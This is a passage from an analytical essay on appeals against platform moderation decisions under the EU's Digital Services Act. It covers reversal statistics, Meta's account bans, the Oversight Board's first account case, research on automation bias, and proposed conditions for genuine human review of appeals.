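The Centre reviewed over 2,100 cases about posts that platforms had left up and fewer than 600 about removed posts, although Douek worried that appeals mostly serve people who want their own posts back. Cases about posts left up are more common partly because organisations file disputes in bulk. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three groups that campaign against hate speech or for better reporting, and the Centre agreed with them 68 percent of the time. In cases from the Slovak group digiQ, it overturned 84 percent of the platforms' decisions. An experienced organisation can pick clear violations to dispute, so this doesn't mean that platforms get 84 percent of their decisions about Slovak hate speech wrong.

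Another body, the Berlin-based User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the cases it concluded in 2025. The rate was 72.1 percent in cases where it examined the substance, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is useful. But they also acknowledge that platforms often ignore its recommendations. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta.

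A platform can lose a case before an outside body and still leave the post down, so the Commission's press release overstates these bodies' power when it describes them as restoring content and accounts. Even when the platform complies, the user may wait months. A Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

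### A million removals

Appeals can have a respectable reversal rate and still correct very few of the wrong decisions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. If 10 percent of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, that makes 5,000 appeals. Users who really broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but if only 2 percent of those 950,000 users do, that adds another 19,000 appeals.

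The reviewers are fairly accurate. Among the removals that users appeal, they reverse 80 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 5 percent of the right ones. They therefore restore 4,000 posts that broke no rule and 950 that did. The platform can truthfully report that it reversed 4,950 of 24,000 appealed decisions, or 20.6 percent. Yet it has restored only 8 percent of the 50,000 posts it wrongly removed, and the other 46,000 stay down.

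The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Reversal rate | Wrongful removals repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 8% |
| Reviewers make no mistakes | 20.8% | 10% |
| Twice as many wronged users appeal | 30.9% | 16% |
| The software makes twice as many wrong removals | 31.8% | 8% |
| Reviewers mistakenly restore 20% of the rule-breaking posts they see, instead of 5% | 32.5% | 8% |

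A reversal rate of about 31 percent could mean that users have become better informed, that the software has become worse, or that reviewers have become too lenient. Perfect reviewers would barely change the rate, because they would reverse more wrongful removals but restore fewer posts by mistake, and these two effects nearly cancel out.

Reviewing all 24,000 appeals would take 200 hours at 30 seconds each and 1,200 hours at three minutes. Even if the extra time made reviewers perfect, the additional 1,000 hours would correct only another 1,000 wrongful removals and prevent 950 mistaken restorations. If clearer notices led twice as many wronged users to appeal, reviewers still spending 30 seconds on each appeal would correct another 4,000 wrongful removals. Clearer notices would also bring in more appeals from people who broke the rules, but a platform that wants to correct more mistakes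 may do better to improve its notices before giving reviewers more time.

How many people appeal seems to depend on the platform's design. Hughes told Jahangir that the number of disputes his Centre receives about a platform probably depends most on how clearly that platform tells users about their right. The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen recalled in the same interview that under an earlier German law, Facebook made its form for reporting illegal posts harder to find than other platforms did, and received far fewer reports.

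### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020, platforms sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. YouTube expected more mistakes, so it generally stopped giving users strikes (warnings that can lead to the loss of a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

That August, YouTube reported that it had removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6 million in the previous quarter. Users appealed about 325,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of those videos, up from 25% in the previous quarter. In September it began bringing back more human reviewers.

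The reversal rate doubled mainly because YouTube had chosen to remove more doubtful videos on sensitive subjects, such as child safety and violent extremism. It preferred wrongful removals to leaving harmful videos up. Because YouTube changed its threshold for removal as well as its reviewers, the episode is not a clean comparison of people with machines. The software was also much weaker than today's LLMs.

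Appeals remained rare even though YouTube knew it was making more mistakes. Users appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about 1.4 percent of the removed videos. Some of the removals that nobody appealed must also have been wrong, but the appeal figures can't show how many.

Facebook, by contrast, lacked the staff to review every appeal, so some users could only register their disagreement. Facebook removed the breast cancer post from Brazil during this period. It also missed more harmful material where it relied on people to find it. Its removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. Any fall in reversals that spring might have meant only that Facebook was considering fewer appeals.

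### Reversals as a minimum

We don't know how users who appeal differ from those who don't, so we can't use the reversal rate to estimate how many removals are wrong. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, three Meta employees, propose using the number of reversals as a minimum instead. They reason that a platform that grants an appeal admits that it broke its own rules by removing the post, so it must have made at least as many wrong removals as it has granted appeals. If few users appeal, this minimum will be far below the true number, but still valid.

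Suppose a platform commits to getting at most 3 percent of its removals wrong. It removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. By its own admission, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, so we can tell that it missed its target without checking a sample.

Some reversals may not be real admissions of error, because a reviewer can restore a post by mistake or out of goodwill. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number of reversals, *ε* the share of reversals that aren't real admissions, and *b* the highest error rate the target allows. The platform has missed its target if

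(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*.

In this example, the conclusion that the platform missed its target holds as long as *ε*, the share of granted appeals that it granted wrongly, is below 36.2 percent. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require waiting for every appeal, because the count of reversals can only go up. If every reversal were a real admission of error, about 64 percent of them would be enough to show that the platform had missed the target.

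The method works only if each reversal counted is of a different removal in the group being examined. If a platform removes a post in January and restores it in March, the reversal counts toward January's removals. The platform must also have set its target for that group before it saw the results.

Another condition is that the reviewer must have the same evidence and apply the same standard as the original decision-maker. This excludes some of the appeals in which a hearing matters most. If the woman who posted the burnt lasagne explains a private joke that nobody could have understood from the post, and the platform restores it for that reason, Agarwal and colleagues would not count the reversal as an admission of error. She was right to appeal, but the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence then available, so her success doesn't show that the software misapplied the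 rule.

In the invented example with 24,000 appeals, the platform reversed 4,950 removals, 950 of them mistakenly, so the method would give a minimum error rate of 0.4 percent. The platform would appear to meet a 3 percent target, although its true error rate is 5 percent. Even if it had granted every appeal, reversals would have amounted to only 2.4 percent of removals, still below the target. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limitation and insist that finding no breach is not evidence of good moderation.

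They apply the same reasoning to harmful posts that a platform leaves up. When the platform removes a post that someone like the neighbour in the parking dispute reported, it has usually admitted that it missed a violation. If it correctly removes at most 1,000,000 posts and later confirms 140,000 such misses, it caught at most about 88 percent of the violations.

A platform can't learn much about how well it moderates by checking whether reversals exceed the number of wrong removals estimated by an audit. Suppose auditors check a random sample and calculate an upper limit on wrong removals, which the true number should exceed only 2.5 percent of the time. The platform could raise an alarm if reversals exceeded this limit. But genuine reversals can't exceed the true number of wrong removals, so the alarm will go off at most 2.5 percent of the time, however bad the moderation is. If moderation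 gets worse and the auditors notice, the limit rises. When the alarm does go off, there is probably something wrong with the audit or the records, which is useful to know.

Outsiders can't yet use the method to hold platforms to an accuracy target under the DSA, because platforms must publish how accurate their automated systems have been but don't have to promise a particular accuracy in advance. The law also doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for each type of decision, set independently of appeal results, alongside the number of reversals.

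Their paper is theoretical and reports no results from Meta or any other platform. The company that employs them has the records to try the method, but it also sets the standard for granting appeals and could keep the minimum low by making that standard strict.

### A rough estimate for Facebook and Instagram

Published figures allow a crude estimate of how many decisions are reversed on appeal on Facebook and Instagram, Meta's two largest platforms. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, they decided about 15.3 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. Their reported reversal rates imply that they reversed about 5.5 million decisions. Trujillo and colleagues count about 228 million moderation actions that the two platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules in the same period. Reversals therefore equaled about 2.4 percent of those actions.

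Meta also estimated, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), that about one in ten of the posts it removed worldwide had broken no rule. If the same rate applied to its actions in the EU, about 23 million of them would have been wrong, and appeals would have corrected at most about a quarter of those.

But the EU reports give a much lower error rate for Meta's automated moderation, about 4 percent on Facebook and 3 percent on Instagram. At those rates, only about 8.6 million actions would have been wrong, and appeals could have corrected up to 64 percent of them. These rates cover only automated moderation in the EU, while the higher rate covers all removals worldwide.

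The figures for appeals and actions don't match exactly either. Some complaints came from people who wanted a post removed, and some reversals concerned earlier decisions. The 228 million actions include measures other than removing posts. Error rates also change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that very briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

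Even under the more favourable estimate, about three million wrong decisions would remain in place after six months of appeals on two platforms. Nearly all of them would involve users who never appealed or whose appeals a reviewer wrongly rejected.

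## When human review is more than a formality

Reversal rates don't show who decided the appeals or how carefully they reviewed them. Many users who lose an account suspect that nobody reviewed their appeal. The Oversight Board addressed their complaints in June 2026, in its first decision on a permanent account closure, although it found that Meta had been right to close that account.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

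The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta closed in 2025. Two of its posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta asked the Board to review the closure, and the Board agreed that such serious threats justified it.

The journalist had also struggled to get a person's attention. Meta dealt with the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, it removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the account open. It identified the threats only on a second review of the account. The Board thinks a lack of specific guidance for reviewers may explain why Meta failed to act sooner.

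More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some couldn't appeal, and others complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell describes a constant stream of users who are "desperate to find a human being" to listen to them.

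People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so these submissions can't show how often Meta closes accounts by mistake. The Board calls many of the experiences anecdotal, but it has received similar complaints since 2020 and responded with principles for the whole industry.

One principle is that an appeal isn't effective if the platform reruns the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". A model given the same account and rule will usually give the same answer. To have a real chance, the user needs a different decision-maker or a way to add something new, so the Board also wants users to be able to give written reasons.

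Neither requirement means a person must decide every appeal. The Oversight Board wants platforms to use AI to make reviews more accurate, and asks them to prioritise human review "in edge cases". It considers this especially important when a single violation can close an account, but it doesn't define an edge case. Because this was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It still can't accept appeals from users who have lost accounts.

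Wisniak would go further, letting LLMs sort appeals but not decide them. She warns that an automated appeal against an automated decision could become a "self-perpetuating loop". The Board's position is easier to defend if the aim is accuracy, because a second model that reads the user's explanation isn't just repeating the first decision. But two models trained on the same reviewers' decisions may still make the same mistakes.

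### Whether people decide account appeals at Meta

In March 2026, Meta stated on a detailed page that people make the final decision on appeals against account closures. In its main announcement the same day, Meta said only that people will "continue to play a key role" in such decisions, which could be true if they decided a fraction of the appeals. On the detailed page, Meta also listed the human role among the things that were not changing, so reports from 2025 are relevant to the assurance too.

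In August 2025, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that more than 500 users had contacted it about closed accounts. Meta often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. According to TechRound, Diego Urbina, whom Meta accused of breaking its child exploitation rules when he was 19, said the company rejected his appeal within minutes. After a local television station asked about his case, Meta reviewed the account and found it had removed it by mistake. ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* says the station sent Meta about 70 accounts to check but never learned how many Meta restored.

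Other users complain that their appeals go unanswered. In CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, a Calgary DJ says he appealed right away and had heard nothing after about 130 days.

The reports continued in 2026. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, had her accounts hacked and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents but made no progress until The New York Times intervened, according to The Next Web. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* contrasts the cases in the Times with Meta's promise about human decisions. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about. That reply defends its new models but doesn't show who decided the appeals.

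These reports show that Meta closed some accounts by mistake and that users' own appeals sometimes failed to get them back. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because journalists choose striking cases and users whose appeals succeed have little reason to call a reporter. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025, but that figure doesn't cover appeals against account closures.

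People outside Meta also cannot tell whether a person decided a particular appeal. A rejection within minutes, like the one Jasmine Ault received in Toronto, suggests that software made the decision, but a reviewer with a short queue could glance at the file and reject an appeal just as quickly. Software could also have produced the rejection that Camille Hanson received after a week.

The most revealing case may be one that a person apparently reviewed. Instagram banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for child exploitation in May 2025. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rules. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about his experience, Meta banned him again. If the BBC's information is right, Meta's assurance of human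 review was true in Ryan's case, but the review did not help him.

Better records would settle part of this dispute. Levi Beers, who lost his Facebook account in January 2026, wrote on the Oversight Board's comments portal that such appeals feel like "a second automated step". He asked for a reference number for every decision and an internal record of whether a human reviewed it. If the record also included how long the reviewer spent on the appeal, an auditor could tell whether someone had read it or only closed it.

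### How review becomes empty

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a process "quasi-automation" when software effectively makes the decision and a person only rubber-stamps it. Ryan may have gone through a process like this. Wagner's examples are drivers of partly self-driving cars, police who search the air passengers an algorithm picks out, and Facebook's outsourced moderators. The moderators had a few seconds for each item and little relevant training, and another algorithm checked their decisions for consistency.

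Wagner suspects that Facebook kept the moderators partly to give the impression that people were in control. This motive is hard to prove, and Wagner accepts that the moderators may also have done work that software couldn't yet do. The reports of moderators spending a few seconds on each item date from before 2019, but Blackwell's more recent description of outsourced moderation is similar. Even a conscientious reviewer can't read a user's explanation, check the conversation around a post and think about both in ten seconds.

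Even a reviewer with more time may rely too much on the software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. One reason is automation bias. A reviewer might fail to notice that a hacker had taken over an account because the software raised no alert. Or she might uphold a ban for child exploitation because the software flagged a photograph, even though the woman in it is plainly an adult.

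One study Green cites found that London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Others found that automation bias persists after training, and even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

Explanations from the software don't reliably help reviewers catch its mistakes. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when they had nothing to do with how the system worked. This is a particular problem with LLMs, which can write a persuasive paragraph in support of almost any decision. Platforms should therefore have reviewers form their own view before they see the model's answer.

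Human reviewers can also make mistakes when they disagree with software. American judges have often overridden software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A newer review is a little more encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. If Meta's models really are more accurate than its reviewers on scams, adding a reviewer who sees the model's answer could increase mistakes, while adding someone who knows how a community uses a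 slur is more likely to reduce them.

Much of this evidence comes from tasks in which a person checks a prediction using much the same information as the software. Appeals can be different because the user may supply information the software never had, such as proof that she was in hospital when a hacker posted from her account. Green's survey also includes an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of a tool's errors. Green wants public agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and to get public approval, but he doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. A platform has no electorate to ask for approval, but it could at least test its reviewers before it promises users human review.

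New information helps only if the reviewer receives it. A second moderator who sees only the post and the rule is in the same position as the first one. The Board's objection to running the same inputs through the same process again therefore applies to people as well as machines.

A reviewer may also understand a case well but be unable to act on her judgment. Suppose she thinks an Instagram user deserves a month's suspension for a threat he made in anger and has since deleted. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Its only penalty short of closing the account is to stop the user from broadcasting live. If he never broadcasts, the reviewer must choose between closing his account, which she thinks is too harsh, and a penalty that barely affects him.

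More discretion would help her, but outcomes would also depend more on which reviewer handles the case. The Board warns that overly detailed instructions can lead to a "robotic analysis", while vague ones can produce different results from the same information. It recommends detailed criteria that still leave room for context.

### Which cases reach a person

Good reviewers can help only with the cases they see. When Wagner wrote, Facebook's system took into account how many users had complained about a post, the urgency of the complaint, any media coverage and whether the complaint came from a privileged source, such as a judge. The journalist with the bullseye over her face got attention because she knew people at Meta, and several wrongly banned users got it because a reporter called. Someone without connections or a story that would interest a reporter has to rely on the platform's ordinary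 way of choosing cases.

In the example of the burnt lasagne, software sent posts with scores between 0.60 and 0.95 for review. This method relies on the assumption that the posts with uncertain scores are the ones on which people would disagree. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this assumption in October with a cheap commercial model and 142,658 online comments. Several people had already rated each comment, so Yadav knew what share considered it toxic. Disagreement was greatest when half of them called a comment toxic.

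The model's confidence did not predict these disagreements. In random pairs of one comment from the most divisive quarter and one from the rest, the model was less confident about the divisive comment only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. It gave one sarcastic comment a 96 percent chance of being toxic, but only 30 percent of the human raters thought it was. A platform that relied on this score would have removed the comment without human review.

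Yadav got better results by also asking the model narrower questions, such as whether a comment was obscene, threatening or insulting. If the model's answers to several of these were uncertain, people were more likely to have disagreed about the comment. This method picked the more divisive of two comments 75 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of the time on a second set of 7,599 comments, which concerned hate speech and came from another platform. A platform would need to test the method on its own posts before using it.

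The finding about confidence may not apply to every system, either. A specialist toxicity classifier trained on the same collection of comments was usually less confident about the divisive ones. Yadav didn't test the models Meta uses for moderation.

The best way to choose cases also depends on what the platform wants from its reviewers. In Yadav's main calculation, the penalty is 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for asking a person. If people are evenly split on whether a comment is toxic, the expected penalty for removing it is half of 1, or 0.5. That equals the penalty for human review, so the platform gains nothing by asking someone about the most divisive comments. With these penalties, the model's own confidence was the better way to choose cases for review.

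That result depends on treating a wrongful removal as a minor harm. If removing a harmless comment also counted as a loss of 5, removing the evenly disputed one would have an expected loss of 2.5, far more than the 0.5 for asking a human. So when a platform decides which posts humans should review, it is also deciding how much weight to give the harm to a wrongly silenced user.

This is a problem for the Board's proposal to prioritise edge cases. A platform might use the model's confidence to decide what counts as an edge case, and close accounts for child exploitation only when that confidence is very high. The users it wrongly accuses would then be the least likely to get human review.

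For permanent account closures, it would be safer to give users human review on request, whatever the software's confidence score, because the severity of a penalty is easier to establish than the difficulty of a case. People could also check random samples of the decisions with high confidence scores.

### A test of real review

Human review can fail in several ways, so a platform needs to do more than add a person to the process. The table lists six conditions for real human review of an appeal, and the dignity argument that each mainly serves.

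| Condition | What it requires | Dignity argument it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A new decision-maker | A person who took no part in the first decision and forms a view before seeing the software's answer | Role reversal, if she lives under the same rules |
| Written submissions | The user can explain what happened and attach evidence, and the reviewer reads it | Being heard |
| The full record | The reviewer sees the post, the conversation around it and the account's history, as well as any score | Not being treated as an object |
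| Enough time | The reviewer can consider what this user did and what the penalty would mean for him | Susienka's demand that a person bear the moral weight |
| Power to reverse | The reviewer can restore the post or account, or choose a lighter penalty | Mercy, which Henderson and Brennan-Marquez link to role reversal |
| Reasons | The user gets an answer to the points he made, and somebody stands behind it | Answerability |

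The Santa Clara Principles already call for a new reviewer, reasons for the outcome, and a chance for the person appealing to supply information. Enough time and the power to reverse the decision matter just as much. A reviewer with ten seconds will probably read none of the file, even if all of it is available, and an hour of review won't fix a mistake if the reviewer can't change the result.

A reviewer most needs the full record when software has closed an account because it resembles other accounts. A fraud score shows that the account looks like those of known fraudsters, but to judge this user, the reviewer needs to see the messages he sent and the logins that triggered the score. The platform may have to withhold some of this from the user so that real fraudsters don't learn how to escape detection, but that reason doesn't apply to its own reviewer.

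Giving reviewers enough time is the expensive condition. If 100,000 users a month appealed against closed accounts and each reviewer spent 130 hours a month on appeals (both numbers are invented), the platform would need about six reviewers at 30 seconds per appeal, or about 260 at 20 minutes. A large platform could afford 20-minute reviews for account closures, though probably not for every deleted comment. The real number of appeals could be much higher. McConnell writes that Meta closes billions of accounts a year, and although many of those closures are legitimate, the platform can't assume that everyone who appeals is a spammer.

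Users evidently want reasons, too. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, and the most common was that a platform had restricted an account, post or service without properly explaining why, according to Notebookcheck. The reasons needn't name the moderator who wrote them. Wagner treats heavy liability combined with little control as a sign of quasi-automation, so a senior employee who can change the rule, rather than the moderator, should answer for the decision.

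An independent LLM could meet most of these conditions, but the role-reversal argument and Susienka both require a person. Even a human reviewer who met all six conditions would not fully satisfy Susienka, who wants a person to make the first decision in serious cases.

Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a platform meets the conditions. Wagner proposes that a reviewer with real authority should disagree with the machine regularly. But even a careful reviewer would rarely disagree with accurate software, and a rule that rewarded disagreement would encourage her to reverse good decisions.

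Planted cases would be a better check. An auditor could add 50 account closures that Meta already knows to be wrong, with the users' explanations, to the ordinary queue. A careful reviewer would reverse most of them, while one who always confirms the software's decision would reverse none. The auditor would also have to plant some correct closures with moving but false explanations, because otherwise a reviewer who restores every account would get a perfect score.
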